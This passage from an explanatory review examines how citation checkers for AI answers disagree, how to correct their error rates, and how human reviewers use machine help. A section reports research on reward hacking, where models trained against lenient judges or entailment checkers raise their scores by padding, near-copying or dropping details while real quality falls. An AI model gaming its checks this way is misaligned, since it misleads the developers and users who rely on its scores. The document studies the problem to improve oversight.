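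Oumi also compared two versions of Google's system. In October 2025, 37% of the overviews with correct answers had incomplete support. In February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, 56% did. Oumi used the same questions and checker both times, so this comparison is fairer than the one between the two audits. But if the newer overviews were longer or paraphrased their sources more freely, the checker could have flagged more of them even if the sourcing was no worse. Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. The first objection has little bearing on support, because a checker doesn't need the right answer to compare a claim with its source. The second is a good reason not to apply the rate to ordinary searches.

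### Research agents that search more

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, audited reports that 14 models wrote with web search on 130 research questions. A program extracted each sentence with its links and downloaded the cited pages. The team then tested whether each link worked, and a model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence.

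For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. Support was lower, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an earlier audit of search engines and research agents, reports a similar range of 40% to 80% for citation accuracy, but it used a different judge and different questions.

In another experiment, Onweller and colleagues limited how many tool calls (such as searches) two of the models could make. The table shows the share of citations that passed the support test.

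| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper summarises this as an average fall of about 42%, but the figure is in percentage points and averages a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 with a 22-point fall for Claude. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each row, and the percentages at two calls could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude.

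Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information to keep track of. This is plausible, since the links still worked and the cited pages stayed relevant while support fell. But the checker's design could also explain part of this pattern. The judge compares a sentence with one page at a time. An agent that has read a hundred pages probably writes more sentences that combine several of them, and each citation in such a sentence can fail even if the pages support it together. The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge marks uncertain cases as failures.

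The fall is better evidence than any single percentage because the judge stayed the same throughout. People would have to label citations from both the shortest and the longest searches to find out how much of the fall comes from worse sourcing. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts to calibrate it, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

### The same answers under five checkers

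*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an audit's result depends on its checker. Four open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families answered questions that required several scientific papers, both with the published prompts of two research agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and without an agent. Five checkers then judged the same answers.

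The most lenient checker flagged about 3% of citations from models without an agent as unsupported. With the strictest checker, the rate was roughly 14% to 18%. Agents' rates were a few percentage points higher than those of models without an agent at each level of strictness, so the two ends of the range don't describe exactly the same answers. For any one set of answers, the strictest checker flagged about three to six times as many citations as the most lenient one.

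Goo and colleagues also tested the checkers on 208 human-labelled claims from SciFact, the biomedical dataset:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | False alarm rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 10% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's support judge | 50% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 54% | 92% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 30% | 70% | 96% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 25% | 75% | 97% |

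The checkers differ mainly in strictness. Goo and colleagues calculated nearly equal AUROC scores for three of them (0.88 for AttrScore, 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for the entailment model). With a different cut-off, the entailment model could therefore have been about as lenient as AttrScore and made a similar number of mistakes.

The prompt also matters. Goo and colleagues had used these same 208 claims to choose AttrScore's prompt. On 802 other claims, the checker accepted 94% of the supported claims and caught 48% of the unsupported ones with that prompt, compared with 87% and 72% with a more standard prompt. GPT-4o's low score is also hard to reconcile with Kumar's tests, in which it did well on SciFact. The two teams used different prompts and prepared the evidence differently, so a description of a checker needs to include both of these as well as the model's name.

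### How much of the higher rate is false alarm

Goo and colleagues attribute much of the rise from 3% to 18% to strict checkers rejecting sound citations. As with ALCE, when most citations are sound, even a modest false alarm rate can make the measured rate of unsupported citations several times the true rate.

The SciFact figures can't be applied directly to the agents, though. If the entailment model had wrongly flagged 75% of the agents' sound citations, its measured rate would have been far above 18%. The agents' sentences were probably easier to match because the models wrote them with the passages in view, while SciFact's annotators wrote claims without seeing the cited abstract. The abstracts also refute all 71 of SciFact's unsupported claims, so the set leaves out citations that are merely irrelevant.

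A sample of 300 of the agents' citations allows a rough estimate of how many flags were false alarms. Based on the published percentages, AttrScore flagged 13 citations, GPT-4o 20 and the entailment model 53. If AttrScore caught about half of the bad citations, as it did on SciFact, the sample would contain at most about 26 bad citations, assuming all 13 of its flags were correct, and fewer if some were wrong. At least half of the entailment model's flags would then be false alarms. People did not label these 300 citations, so the true number is unknown.

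### Agreement on what to pass and what to flag

On the same 300 citations, Goo and colleagues measured how well each pair of checkers agreed, separately for passing and flagging. Agreement on flags is 2B / (2B + D), where B is the number of citations that both checkers flagged and D is the number that only one of them flagged. This is the same as the F1 score of one checker with the other as the reference. For agreement on what is supported, B is instead the number that both passed. The published figures imply these counts for one pair:

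| | Entailment model flagged | Entailment model passed |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore flagged | 9 | 4 |
| AttrScore passed | 44 | 243 |

Agreement on flags is 18 / (18 + 48), or 0.27, and agreement on supported citations is 486 / (486 + 48), or 0.91. Across the three pairs, agreement ranged from 0.27 to 0.30 on flags and from 0.90 to 0.96 on supported citations.

The high figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because both checkers pass most citations. Two checkers that flagged 13 and 53 citations at random would still agree at about 0.89 on which citations are supported, but only at about 0.07 on which to flag. The real checkers' agreement on flags was much better than chance, though still poor.

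For this pair, the difference in strictness explains much of the disagreement. The entailment model also flagged 9 of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged, and with such unequal totals the measure could not have exceeded 0.39. The disagreement between AttrScore and GPT-4o is more worrying because they flagged similar numbers of citations, 13 and 20, but had only 5 in common. A reader who opened only the citations flagged by one checker would miss most of those flagged by the other, and comparing the two lists does not show which is better. These figures are imprecise because there were so few flags. The 95% confidence interval for AttrScore and GPT-4o runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

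### Newer judges disagree too

A test from October 2026 suggests that judges newer than AttrScore (2023) and GPT-4o (2024) can still differ widely, though it covered made-up content in general, not citations. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five judges looked for such content in 200 answers from each of two small models acting as dental hygiene coaches. The share of answers flagged ranged from 3.5% to 39%, depending on the judge and the model. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged one model's answers 17.5 percentage points more often than the other's. The other four judges, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, found gaps of between 1 and 3.5 points, too small to rule out chance. The choice of judge therefore affected both the rates and the comparison between the models.

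*ASSERT* (2026) reports a similar effect in an audit of deception. On identical transcripts, the measured rate was 80% with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and 95% with Grok 4.3. Audits can handle this by publishing a range. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* reports that between 1 in 25 and 1 in 5 claims lacked support from the cited video, depending on the subject and the strictness of the check.

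### What an audit must state

Readers can compare two audits' rates only if both teams report the following:

- **The sample and unit.** This covers the product version, dates and queries, whether the rate counts claims, citations or whole answers, and how it treats sentences without a citation.
- **The evidence.** The checker may have read one cited page or all of them, and whole pages or extracts. Goo and colleagues warn that cutting passages to a fixed length can inflate the unsupported rate severalfold. Pages that the researchers couldn't download need a separate count.
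- **The checker.** Its model version, prompt and cut-off all affect the rate, as do the rules for partial support, conflicting sources and uncertain cases.
- **The checker's errors.** The team needs a catch rate and a false alarm rate, measured against human labels on citations from the audited system. The labelled sample must include enough citations that the checker passed to estimate what it missed.

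The first three items show whether two audits measured the same thing. Readers need the error rates to correct the measured rate and estimate how many citations are actually bad.

Comparing two products is safer when both are run through one checker on the same queries, but the checker may still be more lenient with one product than the other, as GPT-OSS was in the 2025 TREC trial. Each product therefore needs its own labelled sample. Publishing the answers and downloaded pages would also let other researchers apply a different checker to the same evidence.

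## Experiments that train a model against a checker

A developer can also use a checker during training, by rewarding a model for sentences that the checker passes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In best-of-n selection, which is simpler, the model writes n answers and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. Both methods change the text that the checker judges, so error rates measured beforehand may no longer apply.

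### How selection concentrates a checker's errors

Suppose that 20% of a model's drafts of a sentence are supported, and that a checker passes 90% of supported drafts and 10% of unsupported ones. A program picks a draft that the checker passes, or any draft if the checker rejects them all. If the checker's errors are independent, the chosen drafts look like this:

| Drafts to choose from | Passed by the checker | Actually supported | Catch rate |
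|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 20% | 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 49% | 58% |
| 16 | 99% | 69% | 3% |

Choosing from 16 drafts more than triples the share of supported sentences. But the checker's score rises much further, and the checker now catches only 3% of the unsupported sentences, because selection has already removed nearly all the ones it could detect. A developer who assumed it still caught 90% would conclude from the 99% pass rate that almost every sentence was supported, when 31% are not. Selection had a milder form of this effect on ALCE's "best of four" answers, raising their automatic recall more than their human ratings.

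Reinforcement learning can go further, because the model learns what high-scoring answers have in common. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A model can't learn to reproduce the noise, but it can learn a habit that raises its score through the bias, such as writing long answers. If the habit also makes answers worse, quality can fall while the score keeps rising.

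### Summaries rewarded for entailment

The clearest comparison with human ratings comes from news summaries. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded a model for one-sentence summaries that a T5 entailment model classified as supported by the article. They tested two strengths of a penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour. For 100 articles, three people rated each summary and rejected it if any detail was unsupported.

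| Summariser | Accepted by the entailment model | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64% | 27% |
| Trained with the stronger penalty | 83% | 39% |
| Trained with the weaker penalty | 95% | 57% |

Human ratings therefore rose with the checker's score, and by nearly as many points. But after training with the weaker penalty, the checker rejected only about 5% of summaries while people rejected 43%, so it caught at most about 12% of the summaries that people rejected. Before training, the same calculation gives a maximum of 50%.

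The summaries also became shorter, falling from about 22 words to 18. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose entailment label had changed during training with the stronger penalty. In 27 of them the summarizer had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader, such as "returned to Earth" for "landed in Florida". These changes make claims less likely to be unsupported but also less informative, yet raters found the summaries from the weaker penalty more concise and better at covering the main point. The summaries copied barely more text from the source than before. The smallest model did much worse, and its summaries ended up half as long as the human-written ones.

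Most of the remaining errors were names, numbers and job titles that the article didn't contain. One summary correctly called a man an ambassador, but the article never mentioned his job. The entailment model accepted most of these errors, and Roit and colleagues note that training can't remove errors that the reward doesn't detect.

### GopherCite

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built the reward from human judgments. Their system, GopherCite, is a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that answers a question and quotes a web page word for word as evidence. Raters compared pairs of answers and marked whether each was plausible, meaning a sensible reply to the question, and whether its quotation supported it. The team trained a smaller reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs to predict these judgments.

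The table gives the share of answers that people rated both plausible and supported. Natural Questions contains mostly short factual questions, and ELI5 contains questions that call for explanations.

| Version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on good examples only, first answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 61% | 46% |
| Trained on good examples only, best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
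| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for ELI5) | 75% | 67% |

Human ratings clearly rose when the reward model chose among many answers. The gain from reinforcement learning alone is less certain, since each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points. Reinforcement learning also made the answers less varied. Menick and colleagues suggest this is one reason choosing among 64 answers helped the model trained this way less on Natural Questions.

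On ELI5, the share of plausible answers from the reinforcement-learning version of GopherCite fell as the reward model chose from more candidates. An answer can be supported by its source without explaining anything. For example, when asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing that claim.

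The reward model can also determine when GopherCite replies "I don't know". When the system attempted only 70% of the questions, the share of good answers among those it attempted rose from 80% to about 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to about 80% on ELI5. But good answers as a share of all questions fell to roughly 63% and 56%. Reporting results only for attempted questions therefore makes a cautious system look better than it is for someone who needs an answer.

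Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. Raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported but only 22% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues partly blame the format, because a system that must quote a source can't easily give a true answer that nobody has written down. They add that a quotation may come from an unreliable page or be cherry-picked, and that some claims need several pieces of evidence or an argument connecting them.

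### Rewards for citation recall and precision

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, turned ALCE's formulas into rewards. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on ChatGPT's cited answers. Then they had it write several versions of each sentence, kept the highest-scoring ones, and trained it on those. Finally, they used reinforcement learning. The reward counted correct facts as well as citation recall and precision.

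On ELI5, citation recall rose from 49.7% to 60.9% and precision from 45.7% to 60.2%. Nobody measured whether human ratings also rose. Huang and colleagues read 30 answers to classify the citation errors but did not compare them with earlier answers.

These gains are hard to interpret because the same T5 entailment model selected the training sentences and produced the final scores, while reinforcement learning used a smaller checker, AttrScore, as the reward. Selection alone raised ELI5 recall by 9.1 points, and reinforcement learning alone raised it by 1.6. Selection may be the better method, but its score also benefits from any mistakes the T5 model makes in both selection and scoring.

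Huang and colleagues noticed that answers followed the wording of their sources more closely after training. On questions from *ExpertQA*, which they had not used in training, the share of sentences that AutoAIS accepted rose from 51% to 66%, while the number of sentences fell by 14%. A separate score for factual accuracy stayed at about 83%. When they rewarded only citations, the model found fewer of the expected answers, with the largest drop on questions that ask for a list, from 17.5% to 12.6%. Rewarding only correct answers had the opposite effect, and citation recall on one dataset fell from 78% to 50%.

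### Newer rewards for grounding and citation

A model can raise its share of supported claims by writing about something other than what it was asked. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a checker that splits an answer into claims and compares them with web search results. They tried several rewards and had GPT-4o compare the trained model's answers with the original model's.

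| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding detail as well as support produced the best factual scores but the least useful answers, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes identified his profession and then recited facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance lowered the support score by less than two points, and GPT-4o rated the resulting answers better than the original ones. Chen and colleagues collected no human ratings, citing the expense.

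Chen and colleagues used the checker as a filter, training the model on whichever of ten answers had the highest share of supported claims. After training, the share of supported claims in the model's answers rose to 55.9%, but the answers contained about a quarter fewer supported claims.

Rewards can also lead a model to cite more sources. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that a search agent trained with a citation-aware reward cited more pages and met more of the listed requirements than one rewarded only for right answers. It also kept searching more as training went on. The comparison doesn't include human ratings, so the extra pages could be useful evidence or padding.

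The wording of a judge's prompt becomes part of the training goal. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases 60% of its citation reward on a score for recall and precision, and 40% on formatting. The judge's prompt defines full support partly as the statement and source being "almost identical". A judge that follows this wording would reward near-copying over a sound paraphrase. The definition also requires support for only "most" of the information, so a small invented detail could pass.

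Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers but ignores citations doesn't improve the citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained this way. Compared with the original model, none showed a statistically significant change in how often it attached a citation to words it hadn't taken from that source.

### When a stronger judge disagrees

Two studies from 2026 compared a training judge's scores with those of stronger judges as training went on. Both used rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer should contain, so they don't test citations directly. But the judge's task is similar, because it must decide whether a text states something.

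*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. The judge that supplied the reward during training was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers counted the requirements that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three panel models rejected.

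| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score rose steeply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The most common mistake, in about a third of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a requirement. Citation checkers make the same mistake when they treat partial support as full support.

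Some problems remained even with a better judge. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors.

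In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that answer quality can fall as training continues. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers to a separate set of health questions. Claude's score peaked at 31% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. If Claude were only stricter by a constant amount, its score would have kept rising too. On scientific questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Neither study had people rate the trained answers, so errors shared by all the judges would go undetected.

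*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* cites Mahmoud and colleagues' results as a reason to measure a citation judge's leniency before training with it. Judges with similar F1 scores can train a model to behave differently. A lenient judge rewards claims that go beyond their sources, while a judge that rejects many sound citations probably teaches the model to stay close to the source's wording.

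### Improving a model with an imperfect reward

The same paper answers this worry by citing earlier research, which found that a stronger model can improve a lot with feedback from a weaker one. The summaries are good evidence for this, because the share that people accepted doubled even though the checker was far too lenient. The reward only needs to be higher for supported claims than for unsupported ones among the answers the model writes. That difference may shrink as training removes the obvious errors, so a developer has to know when to stop.

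Yang and colleagues tried to delay the decline by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's requirements at each step. This raised Claude's average score late in training from 50% to 57% on scientific questions and by one or two points on medical ones. But the ordinary run had peaked at 67.5% on the scientific questions, so stopping it there would have helped more. Finding the peak requires a second judge, which in their case cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

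Researchers usually use a separate judge to check the final result as well. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used two judges that did not see the training rubric, one of them from a different model family than the training judge, and the gains remained under their scoring. The separate judge also needs testing, because Ding and colleagues found that a checker's accuracy can vary greatly between kinds of text, and training produces a new kind of text.

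Combining several criteria worked in the experiments by Huang and Chen, where correctness or relevance limited what the model could gain from citations or support alone. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) similarly adds a reward for the right answer to a reward for reasoning steps that the evidence supports. But each criterion has weak points, and the results depend on how the criteria are weighted. When Chen and colleagues gave detail ten times as much weight in the combined reward, GPT-4o's preference for the trained model fell from 52% to 46%.

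Fresh human labels address the problem most directly. Menick and colleagues collected ratings of their latest models' answers and added them to the reward model's training data, in four rounds for short answers and two more for long ones. Their main comparisons use the final models, so they don't show how much each round contributed. Even a small set of new labels can reveal a failure. In the example with 16 drafts, a person who checked 100 sentences that the checker had passed would find about 31 unsupported.

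## Dividing the checking between machines and people

Someone with 10,000 citations and few people to check them can run an automated checker over all of them and have people read only the ones it flags. This saves work but misses the bad citations that the checker doesn't flag.

### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 citations (5%) are unsupported. The table uses the error rates Goo and colleagues measured on SciFact for the lenient AttrScore-3B and the strict entailment model. Reading times assume 73 seconds per citation, the time the AIS annotators needed for a conversational answer.

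| | AttrScore-3B | Strict entailment model | No checker, people read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to read | 1,220 | 7,610 | 10,000 |
| Bad citations among them | 270 | 485 | 500 |
| Bad citations nobody reads | 230 | 15 | 0 |
| Reading time | 25 hours | 154 hours | 203 hours |

A random sample of 1,220 citations would contain only 61 bad ones, so people who read the citations AttrScore flags find bad ones more than four times as fast as they would by reading at random. The strict model does little better than chance, because a random sample of 7,610 would contain about 380 bad ones.

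The reading time needed to find each further bad citation rises steeply. Moving from AttrScore to the strict model means reading 6,390 more passages to find 215 more bad citations, or about 36 minutes for each. Checking everything means reading another 2,390 passages to find the last 15, or more than three hours for each. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how much damage one bad citation can do.

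The table assumes that people recognise every bad citation they read and that the SciFact rates apply. Both assumptions are doubtful. For example, when Goo and colleagues ran these checkers on real agents' citations, even the strict model flagged fewer than one in five.

### Correcting a measured rate

A checker's flags can also be used to estimate how many citations are bad. The raw counts are misleading, since AttrScore would flag 12.2% of this set and the strict model 76.1%, when the true share is 5%. But if the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true share. Let b be the share of bad citations, c the catch rate, f the false alarm rate and m the share that the checker flags. Then:

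m = c × b + f × (1 − b), so b = (m − f) / (c − f)

For AttrScore this gives (12.2 − 10) / (54 − 10) = 5%, and for the strict model (76.1 − 75) / (97 − 75) = 5%. The formula dates from 1978 and comes from epidemiology, where it is used to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model judges.

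The correction is fragile because the error rates are estimates. If AttrScore's true false alarm rate were 11% instead of 10%, the same flags would imply that 2.8% of citations are bad. When the error rates are estimated only from the 208 SciFact claims, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points for AttrScore and 32 for the strict model, around an estimate of 5%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then using the remaining labels on whichever class contributes more uncertainty.

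People could do better here without a checker by labelling a random 208 of the 10,000 citations, which would give a margin of error of about 3 points. The correction's advantage is that it lets a developer reuse old labels on new material, as long as the checker's error rates stay the same.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a model judge's error rates can differ between the systems it grades. In the experiment, model judges graded two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the difference between one judge's catch rate and false alarm rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to both models could make the more accurate model look worse, with a confidence interval that made the wrong ranking seem conclusive. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error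 rates separately for each system before comparing them.

### A small human sample and a large automatic one

A method called prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the checker only to adjust them. Suppose people label a random 400 of the 10,000 citations and find 24 bad ones, or 6.0%. AttrScore flags 14.0% of this sample but only 12.2% of the whole set. The sample evidently contains more than its share of suspicious citations, so it probably contains slightly too many bad ones as well. The estimate should therefore come down:

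estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (flagged share of whole set − flagged share of sample)

The best weight λ depends on how well the flags predict the human labels. For AttrScore's error rates it is about 0.2, which gives an estimate of 6.0 − 0.2 × 1.8 = 5.6%. A weight of 1 would give 4.2%, and that estimate would be less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

With a checker this weak, the adjustment adds about as much information as 35 extra labels. A checker that caught 90% of bad citations with a 2% false alarm rate would make the 400 labels as informative as nearly 1,000. In Fiedler's simulations, the method's confidence intervals stayed reliable even with poor judges, while the 1978 formula often failed when the two models shared error rates. ARES, a toolkit for evaluating retrieval-augmented generation, also uses this method. Neither method identifies which citations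 are bad.

### A flagging rule with a guaranteed catch rate

An editor who needs to find the bad citations might want to choose the catch rate in advance. Goo and colleagues propose a rule for this, based on a technique called split conformal prediction:

1. Collect n citations that people have labelled unsupported.
2. Have the checker score each one for support, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
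3. Multiply n + 1 by the target catch rate and round up. Call the result k.
4. Flag every new citation that scores no higher than the kth score on the list.

Suppose an editor has 25 unsupported citations and wants to catch 90%. Then 26 × 0.9 = 23.4, which rounds up to k = 24. If the five highest scores on the list are 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63 and 0.90, the threshold is 0.63, the 24th lowest score.

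The rule works because a new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The 25 known scores leave 26 possible positions, and 24 of these are at or below the threshold, so the chance of catching the new citation is 24/26, or 92%. This holds however the scores are distributed. Goo and colleagues confirmed that the rule caught about 92% with 25 examples, while a threshold that covered 90% of the examples caught only 85%. The difference disappeared with about 200 examples.

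The guarantee holds on average over the sets of 25 examples the editor might have collected. For roughly a quarter of those sets, the threshold's true catch rate would be below 90%. Higher targets need more examples, with at least 99 for a 99% catch rate.

More importantly, the known examples must resemble the errors the checker will need to catch. Goo and colleagues set their threshold using questions about research papers, paired with irrelevant passages from the same paper. These were easy to reject, with an average support score of 0.20. SciFact's unsupported claims averaged 0.50 because their passages were about the right subject. A threshold that caught 90% of the easy examples caught 37% of the harder ones, and one that caught 98% of the easy examples caught 61% of the harder ones.

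This casts doubt on the small workload that Goo and colleagues report for real agents. When set to catch 90% of bad citations, the rule flagged about 3% of OpenScholar's citations and 6% of PaperQA2's. A rule that flags 3% of citations can't catch 90% of the bad ones if more than about 3.3% are bad.

Goo and colleagues recommend resetting the threshold using errors from the system under review, which restores the guarantee but produces more flags. If 5% of citations are bad, people have to label about 500 random citations to find 25 errors. They can't save time by labelling only flagged citations, because that would leave out the errors the checker misses.

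The published tool also runs a keyword search for a better source before it sends a flagged citation to a person. In a test with known answers, a keyword search ranked the right passage first 69% of the time. The checker then has to confirm that the new passage supports the claim, because a keyword search can't distinguish support from contradiction. The search seldom helped on real agents' answers, because most flagged claims had no support in any of the available passages.

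### People who see the machine's work

Reviewers may judge a citation differently after seeing a machine's assessment of it. The experiment closest to citation checking is *To Believe or Not To Believe* by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in which 162 members of the public checked AI answers about three news articles on wildlife conservation. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw three passages picked out by a keyword search, and a third saw only an AI explanation. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

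| Material shown | Time per answer | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but people with the explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers. They were as confident in their judgments as the other groups.

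The design probably exaggerates the danger. Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was right. An honest checker would have argued for fewer wrong answers. Still, the result shows what can happen when a checker wrongly passes a citation and justifies its verdict.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had eighty crowd workers judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Workers took about two and a half minutes per claim with ten Wikipedia passages and about one minute with an explanation from GPT-3.5, and were nearly as accurate. But when the explanation was wrong, they were right only 35% of the time, less often than people with no help.

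When people saw arguments for both answers instead of a single explanation, their accuracy rose to 56% on claims where the single explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it had been right. People who saw the passages beside the explanation took as long as those who saw only the passages, and were no more accurate.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several ways of helping human raters at Google DeepMind. Their AI system searched the web and judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. People then judged the 280 sentences on which the system was least confident. Their accuracy improved significantly only when they saw the search results and selected quotations without the system's reasoning or verdict. Seeing the full output helped more when the system was right, but made people less accurate than unaided raters when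 it was wrong.

The newest of these experiments, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people. The tasks included factual questions, spotting deception and spotting unsafe plans. In one condition, people saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, with short reasons. In another, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

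The table compares the accuracy of people with and without help, first on all items and then on those that the AI got wrong.

| Study and help | People alone | AI alone | People with help | People alone, AI wrong | People with help, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, AI explanation | 59% | 78% | 74% | 49% | 35% |
| Si and colleagues, passages | 59% | 78% | 73% | 49% | 54% |
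| Jain and colleagues, search results and quotations | 69% | 60% | 73% | 62% | 64% |
| Shi and colleagues, three answers | 63% | 65% | 62% | 37% | 21% |
| Shi and colleagues, divided task | 63% | 63% | 65% | 36% | 22% |

In most of these tasks, people judged whether something was true, not whether a source supported it. The results still suggest that a citation checker should show the reviewer the relevant passage and withhold its verdict. Help that contained the AI's own answers made people worse at correcting its mistakes, even when their overall accuracy barely changed. The TREC assessors who saw GPT-4o's grades may have been swayed in the same way.

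A machine can find the relevant passage without giving a verdict. Abbott, Chinta and Steinmetz (2024), in *Automated Attribution to Identified Sources (AAIS)*, describe a prototype at Sandia National Laboratories that links an analyst to the exact words that confirm or refute a claim. In a small test, it found 28 of the 40 passages that a person had identified and never mistook a confirmation for a refutation. An analyst who relied only on the links would have missed the other 12, so reviewers still need access to the whole source.

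*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results. People reviewed requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. Unaided, they did worse than the AI on every legal requirement. With its recommendations, they closed the gap and did better than the AI on most requirements. They caught most of the wrong recommendations, though they relied on the AI somewhat too much on every requirement. Reviewers can evidently benefit from an AI's verdict if they also examine the documents closely.

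The kind of help that works also changes as raters gain experience. In a later round by Jain and colleagues, the same pool of raters had become more accurate without help. Showing them the quotations no longer made a difference, and showing them the verdict with its confidence and reasoning now made them significantly less accurate.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

People can also judge items without help, while a program decides whose verdict to use. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise took the majority verdict of several people. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate on 1,918 sentences, and people's majority verdicts were 80.6% accurate. Combining them raised accuracy to 89.3%. People decided only 15% of the cases, but accuracy rose because they were right on 71% of those cases and the AI on only 60%.

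Giving people the quotations raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because many of these raters could have taken part in earlier rounds. Raters with more practice later reached 90.3% without help. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so all these results are slightly optimistic.

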